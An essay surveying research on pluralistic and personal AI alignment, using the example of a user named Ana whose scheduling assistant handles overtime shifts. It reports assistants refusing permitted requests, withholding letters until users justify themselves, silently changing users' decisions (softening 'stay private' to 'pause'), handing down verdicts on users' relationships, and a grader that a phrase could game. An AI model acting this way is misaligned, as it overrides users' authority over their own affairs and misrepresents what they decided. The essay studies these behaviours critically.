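A moral graph is meant to guide a chatbot's answers to everyone, but Ana's assistant only needs to understand Ana. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) wanted something closer to this, a separate reward model for each person. They thought people often form their preferences while thinking about a new situation, so collecting ratings alone would miss something.

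In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched clips from a simple simulated world in which four agents each own an orchard containing apples and rubbish. The participants had to teach the system to recognize when the blue agent was behaving respectfully. The system picks clips that differ a lot from one another and has the person judge each one and explain why. A language model then guesses which features the person is basing those judgments on and suggests others to consider. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a user who seems to care whether the agent stays in its own orchard. The system suggests also considering whether the agent picks up rubbish or steals apples.

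The person can reject the suggestions, or accept them and review the first clips again. The system then asks about clips it is unsure how to judge. Finally, a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new clips as that person would.

To test this, participants labelled 50 clips themselves. The model with the reflective dialogue matched their labels 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version with examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and the model scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it. With so few people, the 12-point gain could plausibly be anything from 4 to 27 points.

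People meant quite different things by "respectful". They used 12 criteria in total, and only two participants used exactly the same set. A small neural network trained on everyone's labels together did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and there ordinary networks trained on 30 labels per person beat the dialogue, scoring 67% to 79%. So the dialogue seems to help most in situations much like Ana's evenings, where people disagree and nobody wants to label dozens of examples.

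However, the comparison can't distinguish between drawing out a participant's view and giving her a new one. Participants labelled the clips after the dialogue, and several told the researchers that the system's suggestions had made them rethink what respect meant. If the system suggests that rubbish matters and a participant then starts judging by rubbish, the system will predict her labels better, even if she didn't hold that view before.

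A suggestion that changes someone's mind may still be a good one. If a friend asks her "what about the rubbish?" and she realises she cares about it, the friend has helped her think. But when a system makes the suggestion, she may adopt it just because it was on the screen. Researchers could better distinguish these cases by having people label some clips before the conversation as well as after it, and by randomly giving different people different suggestions. If people's definitions of respect simply followed the suggestions they were given, the system would be supplying those definitions.

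### The interviewer's influence

The choice of questions affects what ends up on a user's card. Ana's assistant could ask what she pays attention to when she accepts a shift, and she would probably talk about the deposit and the colleagues who rely on her. Asking what she pays attention to at dinner with her friends would also be fair, but it would produce a very different card.

The interviewer also chooses the words on the card. Klingefjord and colleagues published a complete interview with a woman who began by saying that an abortion would be murder. She described how scared she was when she once thought she was pregnant, and the confidence she gets from reading the Bible. Her card, "Religious Adherence", lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", neither of which she had mentioned. She replied "Yes exactly", but said the card should apply only to Christians, because she couldn't encourage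 a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow what she considered a false religion.

The interviewer answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When she still refused, it asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She said, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the interviewer thanked her for submitting her value.

The interviewer had opened by asking how ChatGPT should answer questions like the girl's, and the cards go into a graph for guiding its answers to other people. The interviewer got her agreement by changing the question, and her condition doesn't appear on the card. Perhaps a process meant for people of every religion ought to reject such a condition, but then the interviewer should tell her so and record that she disagreed.

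The rule for when to stop may be part of the explanation. Klingefjord and colleagues had their interviewer ask questions until it could confidently write a card, so the model's confidence determines when the questions end, though the person can edit the card afterwards. In Blair and colleagues' design, the user decides when her definition has settled, although they allowed only one round of revision in their studies to save time.

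Ana's assistant could ask her to write down her own view before it suggests anything, and mark whatever it adds to her words. She should also be able to stop without reaching a conclusion. "Wants every shift until the deposit is paid, misses Thursdays, hasn't decided" is a good card, but an interviewer tasked with producing a finished value may keep pushing her for one.

### Standards for a role

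A moral graph contains other people's judgments as well as the user's. Dewey thought people appraise better with others, which is a reason to involve other people, but it isn't obvious what they should decide.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each AI system follow standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. People other than the user would then help decide what counts as a good assistant. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards of that job, and a general-purpose assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does. The paper rejects the common assumption that a system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or of everyone combined, because preferences change and a list of them leaves out the reasons behind them.

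People already treat accountants much this way. An accountant won't do everything a client asks, but doesn't tell her how to live either. Both can look up the profession's rules.

The standards for a scheduling assistant might require it to show users every offer and never decline one without asking. People who disagree completely about whether overtime is worth it could accept that, because it regulates the assistant and leaves the decision about overtime to Ana. I think this is the best thing about the proposal, but the proposal doesn't guarantee such standards. The same people could instead agree that a good assistant protects its users from overwork, and Ana's assistant would then decline her shifts with the community's approval.

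It also matters who takes part. Ana's employer wants someone to fill the shifts, her friends want her at dinner, and the developer wants subscribers. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that a system can perform almost perfectly and be open about how it works, yet still serve one group at the expense of another. LaCroix therefore treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which the people affected need ways to contest and change decisions. This means that even with an agreed standard, Ana needs somewhere to complain about it.

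### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want to change how systems represent values. One reason is that a record of someone's choices doesn't show whether they chose out of ambition or pressure. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't solve the problem, because they are open to too many interpretations.

They propose *thick models of value*, which restrict what counts as a value and give it a structure, including its justification and its relations to other values. Under such a model, something might count as a value only if it is part of living well, not just a means to something else. The model might also require a connection to real situations and practices, or include a test of whether the value improves on an earlier one. Values cards and the moral graph are their main worked example. They say that a thick model imposes no particular vision of a good life, because it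 works like a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say.

I doubt it is quite so neutral. Acquiring wealth is one of their examples of a merely instrumental want to exclude. Ana works overtime for money, so a system built this way could record her friendships as a value, leave out the shifts, and lean towards free evenings before anyone had asked her. A good interviewer would ask what the money is for. Ana might say she wants a home that no landlord can take away, which could certainly go on a card. But the home counts only after she explains what the money is for, while her dinners with friends count straight away. Dewey's view that ends and means change together also makes it hard to sort wants this way permanently.

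Thick models can still help an assistant ask better questions. If a user says she is interested in healthy living, Edelman and colleagues would have the assistant find out whether she cares about vitality and joy in physical activity or about better test results. She can answer that, and her answer would change the advice. They also suggest, more ambitiously, that a system could help users develop their moral views, though they list distinguishing genuine help from subtle manipulation as an unsolved problem.

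### What may a community decide?

Other people have the strongest claim to a say when a want affects them. If Ana takes every shift, her colleagues get none. They could reasonably agree on a limit of four a week each, and her assistant should respect it even if she would rather have six. She is still free to want every shift, and the assistant should tell her that the limit is why she can't have more, so she doesn't think it is judging her social life.

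How she weighs a flat against her Thursday dinners, though, is up to her. Her friends will mind if she stops coming, and she ought to hear that, but they don't get a say in the decision unless she has promised them something. If having feelings about a want were enough to give people a say, hardly any want would be hers alone, since somebody usually does. A community can offer her evidence. If most people who gave up regular dinners for overtime came to regret it, the assistant could tell her so, and she could decide whether she is like them.

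People also disagree about which wants belong on which side of this line, as the abortion question shows. The woman in the published interview believes that the girl's decision would kill someone. For people who don't believe this, the decision may concern mainly the girl. The trial's participants, asked to advise a chatbot, largely endorsed values that left the choice to her. Two that did well were "Informed Autonomy" and "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses her own conscience and relationship with her faith. Leaving the choice to her seems sensible to me, but a high score for fairness doesn't make it neutral, and someone who thinks a child's life is at stake won't see it that way.

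The girl in the question also took no part. The agreement of 500 people may be a good reason for a chatbot to talk to her in a particular way, but it isn't her consent.

### People who don't want to reflect

All these methods rest on the assumption, shared by Dewey, that it is good to reflect on one's wants. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that free people who reason well will always disagree about what makes a life good, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Talisse (2010), in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)*, argues that Dewey's idea of democracy can't accommodate this pluralism because it rests on one comprehensive ideal of life, growth through inquiry. Someone who values obedience to God, or just a quiet life, could reasonably reject that ideal. Talisse would instead base democracy on the theory of inquiry of an earlier pragmatist, Charles Peirce,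 which he thinks avoids this problem.

His objection also applies to the values interview. Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with values that might lie behind it, such as helping someone find wiser and more experienced people who can give her perspective. But a person who obeys a religious leader may value obedience for its own sake, not as a way to gain perspective. The interview would then have recast her view as one that reflective people find easier to accept.

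Thick models of value are open to the objection Talisse raises against Deweyan democracy, which he calls "thick." According to *In Defense of Democracy as a Way of Life* (2008), a reply to an earlier version of his argument, he uses the word because the theory restricts in advance which values can count as legitimate. Edelman and colleagues also restrict what can count as a value, and regard this as an advantage.

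Some Deweyans reply that Talisse judges Dewey by Rawls's standard and overlooks Dewey's own theory of valuation, in which every end stays open to revision. They are right about Dewey's theory, but some people object to keeping every end open to revision. Other Deweyans say that growth is a very thin ideal, which a monk can satisfy as well as a stockbroker. But if nearly every life counts as growth, the ideal gives an assistant little reason to question Ana's. If it leaves out people who prefer not to examine their wants, Talisse has a point.

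*Deweyan Democracy Defended* (2012) replies that worries about pluralism apply to theories of when the state may coerce people, which isn't the main subject of Dewey's theory. Recommending a way of life is different from forcing it on someone. To judge which an assistant is doing, we can look at what happens to a user who refuses to reflect. If Ana can dismiss the question with one tap and still get her shifts, the assistant has only recommended reflection. But an assistant that won't accept a shift until she has discussed her values, and lets the shift expire in the meantime, has made reflection a condition of getting what she asked for.

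She may have good reasons to refuse. Perhaps she is tired, or her religion already settles the question, or she talked it over with her mother on Sunday and doesn't want to do it again with an app. The assistant can't tell these reasons apart from thoughtlessness, because in each case it receives only "accept every shift". A user who refuses to reflect with an assistant may still reflect on her own or with other people.

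An assistant should therefore let people turn such questions off, and keep them off. It can still tell Ana that a shift clashes with her sister's wedding, which gives her a fact without asking her to examine her life. Her colleagues' limit of four shifts would also still apply. Some people will then spend years pursuing something that one good question would have led them to drop, which Dewey would have thought a real loss. But the assistant doesn't know whether Ana is one of those people, and other people can ask her too.

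## What do deployed assistants do when they doubt what a user wants?

Ana can turn off questions about her life only if the companies behind her assistant let her. The firm that sells it probably built it on a model from a larger developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Both developers have written rules relevant to this, and researchers have begun to study how models behave in practice.

### Judgment or a chain of command

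Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and judgment instead of strict rules. Rules can fail in unforeseen cases, and Anthropic thinks that training Claude on even a narrow rule can affect its behaviour broadly. For example, if Claude were trained to recommend professional help whenever someone brought up an emotional topic, it might come to care more about covering itself than about the person.

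Anthropic accepts that judgment is harder to predict and check than rules. It thinks rules work better when mistakes would be very costly, when the model's judgment may be unreliable, or when flexibility would invite people to manipulate the model. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

OpenAI gives its models a *chain of command*, which ranks instructions by who gave them. A few hard rules come first, mostly against contributing to catastrophes, physical harm or lawbreaking, and neither developers nor users can override them. Instructions from developers who build products on the model come next, and then those from users. Much of the rest is defaults, which are the model's best guess at what people want until they ask for something different.

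OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers that they follow the chain of command, even when some people dislike the result.

This is a good reason for modesty, though OpenAI can't avoid such judgments completely, since it decided what the hard rules forbid and who outranks whom. OpenAI's reason is about society's good, whereas Ana's assistant would be declining shifts for her own good. But a similar worry applies in her case, because a company that trained assistants to disobey people for their own good would be deciding how millions of strangers should live.

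### Goals, wellbeing and reliance

Anthropic explains what it means by the goals behind a request using the example of a user who asks Claude to fix one bug. She probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Claude acts on its guess about her deeper goal by telling her about the other bugs, and she decides what to do about them.

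Claude should let users decide things "within their own life and purview" while also attending to their wellbeing, including their long-term flourishing. If a user says their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Concern for the user's wellbeing shouldn't make Claude paternalistic or dishonest, and Claude has to judge for itself how to balance that concern with respect for their autonomy.

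The constitution allows people to rely on Claude for some tasks, but it matters whether, on reflection, they would endorse that reliance. This test is sensible, but Claude could predict the endorsement without asking for it, as Christiano's approval-directed agent could.

Implicit cues can override some of OpenAI's defaults, such as those for tone and style. Only an explicit instruction can change the defaults for truthfulness and objectivity, so that they don't drift unnoticed. If Ana seems to like short messages, her assistant may write shorter ones, but it presumably shouldn't conclude that she wants a slanted account of her options.

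In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists on discussing whether such a company is ethical. Ana's overtime harms other people far less than cigarettes do, so it would be even harder to defend an assistant that made her justify her overtime first.

OpenAI also says it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In October 2025 it added a section to its Model Spec that discourages replies likely to increase a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

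### Ana under each document

Both documents favour accepting the shifts. Under Anthropic's, overtime is Ana's own decision, and her wellbeing is a reason to mention the dinners, much as Claude would mention a second bug. Declining the shifts without telling her would be paternalistic and probably dishonest. But Claude has to judge whether and how often to raise the dinners, so Ana can't know in advance how much commentary she will get.

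Under OpenAI's guidance, "accept every shift" is an explicit user instruction that no hard rule forbids. OpenAI also wants models that act for people to limit side effects by avoiding nasty surprises and preferring reversible steps. This counts against declining a shift, because it is hard to get back if a colleague takes it two minutes later. A binding acceptance is hard to reverse too, so the same guidance supports checking with Ana about her sister's wedding. The weak point is still the rule that a mistaken instruction may not apply, because the assistant decides what looks mistaken.

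Both documents give the company that supplies the assistant some authority over how it treats Ana. Anthropic calls such companies operators, and wants Claude to respect their reasonable product decisions without asking for a justification. If Ana's employer supplies her assistant, the employer could have it list urgent shifts first, and Ana might assume the order is neutral.

Users have little say in the rules that assistants follow. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Anthropic's staff wrote it with contributions from outside reviewers and several Claude models, and they expect parts of it to look misguided or even "deeply wrong" later. At OpenAI, anyone in the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from many departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes.

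OpenAI also wrote the Model Spec mainly for people, partly so that they can tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. This would help Ana complain, because she could point to a rule her assistant had broken. But the companies still decide whether to change the rules.

### When ChatGPT switched models

The Model Spec covers only the model. OpenAI points out that users interact with a larger product, which also includes memory, monitoring and policy enforcement. A correction can happen in those parts of the product even if the model follows the Spec perfectly.

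In early September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them liked for its warmth, noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. They objected that nobody had told them when the model was switched, that they were paying for a model they had chosen, and that OpenAI was treating adults as fragile.

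After the complaints, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that the system switched models temporarily, for single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI kept the routing, though in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of caution over mental health and would now relax the restrictions in most cases.

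This was an override, and it does badly on the four-part test. Users found out about a particular switch only if they asked, they couldn't refuse it beforehand, and OpenAI's classifier prevailed over their choice.

OpenAI still had a reasonable case for part of it. Someone in acute distress may be temporarily unable to choose well, and a switch lasting one message is about as brief as an intervention can be. But the classifier also has to distinguish that person from people who are grieving or having a bad day, who are the most likely to feel insulted. A short notice that another model had answered would have let users object to a particular switch. The best argument against a notice is that a desperate person might read it as a rejection, which is a reason to word it carefully.

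### When a user changes direction

An assistant may treat a stranger's request differently from the same request at the end of a long conversation. Yang (2026) studied what happens when a user's goals change and the assistant's understanding of her is out of date, in *When History Overrides Intent*.

Yang first collected 118 public reports from users. In one, a user asked an assistant for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had tried that day, pointed out that there had already been several "final" attempts, called this procrastination and refused to help. In another report, an assistant refused a request in much the same way, but this user had authorised it to. The user, a programmer who wanted to learn the architecture unaided, had told the assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, and was delighted when it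 later declined a request for some.

Reports like these can't show how common the behaviour is or what causes it, so Yang tested six models under controlled conditions. Each model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. In some conversations the executive stood by the decision, with or without doubts, and in others came to regret it. The executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the executive's view, either offering Alex the job back or announcing an outside search that closed off Alex's return. Yang ran 45 of these conversations with each model.

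In a second scenario, a founder discussed worries about taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Each model received this scenario 15 times.

| Model | Alex: letters written, of 45 | Of those, letters with changes nobody requested | Company: decision kept / changed / no email, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 / 0 / 15 |
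| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 / 1 / 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 / 8 / 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 / 3 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 / 11 / 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the company) | 45 | 9 | 0 / 13 / 2 |

When Yang asked for the same letters about Alex with no conversation beforehand, the five models still available wrote all 130, so concern for Alex doesn't by itself explain the refusals. Claude withheld the letter 41 times, and in 38 of those it asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. This departs sharply from the constitution, under which Claude may voice its concerns but should then respect the user's wishes about matters within their purview.

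GPT-5.5 wrote every letter. When the executive later asked for its opinion, it always gave one based on the earlier conversation, as the other models nearly always did. It could have objected earlier but did not until asked. In the second scenario, GPT-5.4 never wrote the email the founder wanted. In 13 of 15 cases, it softened the decision to stay private to something such as a pause or a delay. A model that complies in one setting may therefore override its user in another. A company that checked only whether its model produced an email would have counted those 13 cases as successes.

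Asking the executive about the change of mind seems reasonable, since the executive gave no reason for it and Alex's job was at stake. A colleague who had just spent an hour discussing the opposite plan would probably ask too. Withholding the letter until the executive gives a good enough answer is harder to defend. There is no excuse for telling a board that a founder has paused a plan when she has dropped it.

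Yang then studied how such responses affect people. In an online experiment, 360 Americans managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup with help from an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. They first worked with it on a letter urging others to invest. After the startup's lead backer withdrew money, they told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment.

When the assistant simply wrote the cancellation letter, 88% of participants sent it. When it first questioned or resisted the decision, as three versions did, between 47% and 60% sent a cancellation. A fourth version politely asked whether participants wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, and 61% sent one. In the last group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the difference. Three-quarters of this group sent that letter, and 12% sent a real cancellation.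 Ratings of how much the assistant questioned the decision were about as low in this group as in the group whose assistant had complied.

Ana would be in a similar position on her empty Thursday, with the task completed and no sign of disagreement. Forty-five people sent the suspension letter, and Yang asked them what they wanted only afterwards. Eleven said they wanted to cancel. The other 34 said they wanted to suspend, but they may just have been going along with what they had already done.

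The experiment is weaker evidence about the assistants that asked questions. The scenario led every participant to cancel, and even when the assistant complied, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend. Many evidently weren't attached to the decision, so some who held back after a question may have reconsidered. Still, a polite request for permission cut the number of letters about as much as open resistance did. Yang recommends saving such pauses for high-stakes decisions, and few of Ana's shifts would qualify.

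### A million and a half conversations

Yang's users told the assistant what they wanted and had trouble getting it, but other people ask an assistant what they should want. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A small model screened out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest.

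They regard a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. For value judgments, that potential arises when a user relies on the assistant to make moral judgments for her or to tell her what her own values are.

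A conversation gets a rating of "none" when the assistant helps the user clarify her own values. In a mild case, the user sometimes asks for the assistant's opinion on values but keeps her authority. In a moderate case, the assistant becomes the judge of right and wrong, as when a user regularly asks it whether she is a good person. In a severe case, the user systematically hands over moral judgment and says things like "I only trust your ethical guidance".

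Anthropic published approximate rates for each type:

| Potential for distorted | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Rates vary a lot by topic. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software, which make up around 40% of the total. In the severe cases involving value judgments, people asked questions like "am I wrong?" or "does he love me?" over dozens of exchanges. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users that they had to leave, and users rarely pushed back.

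They found signs that some of this had done harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted in a way that didn't fit her values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They found no value judgments in this sample that had actually become distorted.

That is weak evidence that assistants don't distort users' judgment, because the method detects a distortion only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. Someone whose values an assistant had successfully replaced would not complain, because they would see nothing wrong.

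The definition also has a problem. Sharma and colleagues think of values as something each person has to discover for themselves, which sounds like Dewey, but "discover" suggests that the authentic value already exists, as preference purifiers also assumed. If an assistant made up Ana's mind for her while she was still undecided, this definition would make it hard to explain what had gone wrong.

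The ratings are also rough. The larger model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" counts as a match. Two of the four authors list Anthropic as their affiliation, and a third has published with its researchers before. The authors did report unflattering results. They also released their prompts, so other companies can repeat the study on their own users, but outsiders can't check the results against the original conversations.

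### Why did people like them?

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Users may have been misled. A person who hears that she is right and her partner is manipulative may feel better whether or not it is true. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs also gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false.

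But people may also want to defer. Someone who has gone over a break-up for weeks might be relieved to get a verdict, just as Ana might be glad never to think about her evenings again. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't consider deference harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They are concerned with whether it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions at odds with the person's own values, and a thumbs up can't show whether it did.

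Conversations received below-average ratings when they contained signs that someone had made a judgment or taken an action against her own values. But the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs to find those conversations, so low ratings were to be expected. The group doesn't include users who deferred and stayed happy with the result, so the regret it shows doesn't settle whose appraisal counts.

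A better test would randomly give some people a verdict and others help with thinking, then ask both groups a month later what they thought of it. If the people who got verdicts still approved after learning what the alternative was, a developer would have a reason to let them defer to the assistant. The present ratings don't provide that reason, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

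Developers who train on human ratings may be rewarding verdicts without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an assistant to take over. Picking the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how often replies were disempowering, so it wasn't pushing Claude strongly towards verdicts or away from them.

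The model that graded these replies sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained against such a grader could learn to add the phrase and keep giving verdicts.

Anthropic concludes that the problem comes less from Claude pushing people than from people giving up their judgment and Claude obliging "rather than redirecting". But redirecting also corrects what a user says they want. If Ana asks whether she should take Thursday's shift and gets a question about her values, the assistant has decided that she shouldn't want a straight answer. It could instead tell her that it would skip the shift because of what she wrote about her friends, but that its answer would change if she cares more about the deposit. That would answer her question and still let her decide which matters more.

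### What people ask for

People rarely get to tell developers which of these they would prefer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier survey, PRISM, on how an AI model should behave.

Only truthfulness came close to majority support, with 49% asking for it. Most of the other values each had support from fewer than a quarter of people. Even those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. People also disagreed about how human an AI should seem and whether it should have guardrails. A single reward model would have to smooth over these differences.

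Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. The same distinction would help with corrections. Ana's assistant could accept her shifts by default. It would hold her to a limit of two a week, or plan her evenings, only if she had asked it to. People can't express this distinction by choosing the better of two replies.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also cite a meta-analysis in which people preferred automated systems with limited agency that act as advisers. An assistant that declines shifts on its own does not fit this preference well, although some people may change their minds after using a good one.

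The answers averaged 40 words, and half the participants finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes or less. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as people's first thoughts, which puts them closer to prizing than to appraisal. For example, someone who writes that an AI should always be honest may feel differently the first time it brings up the dinners she has missed.
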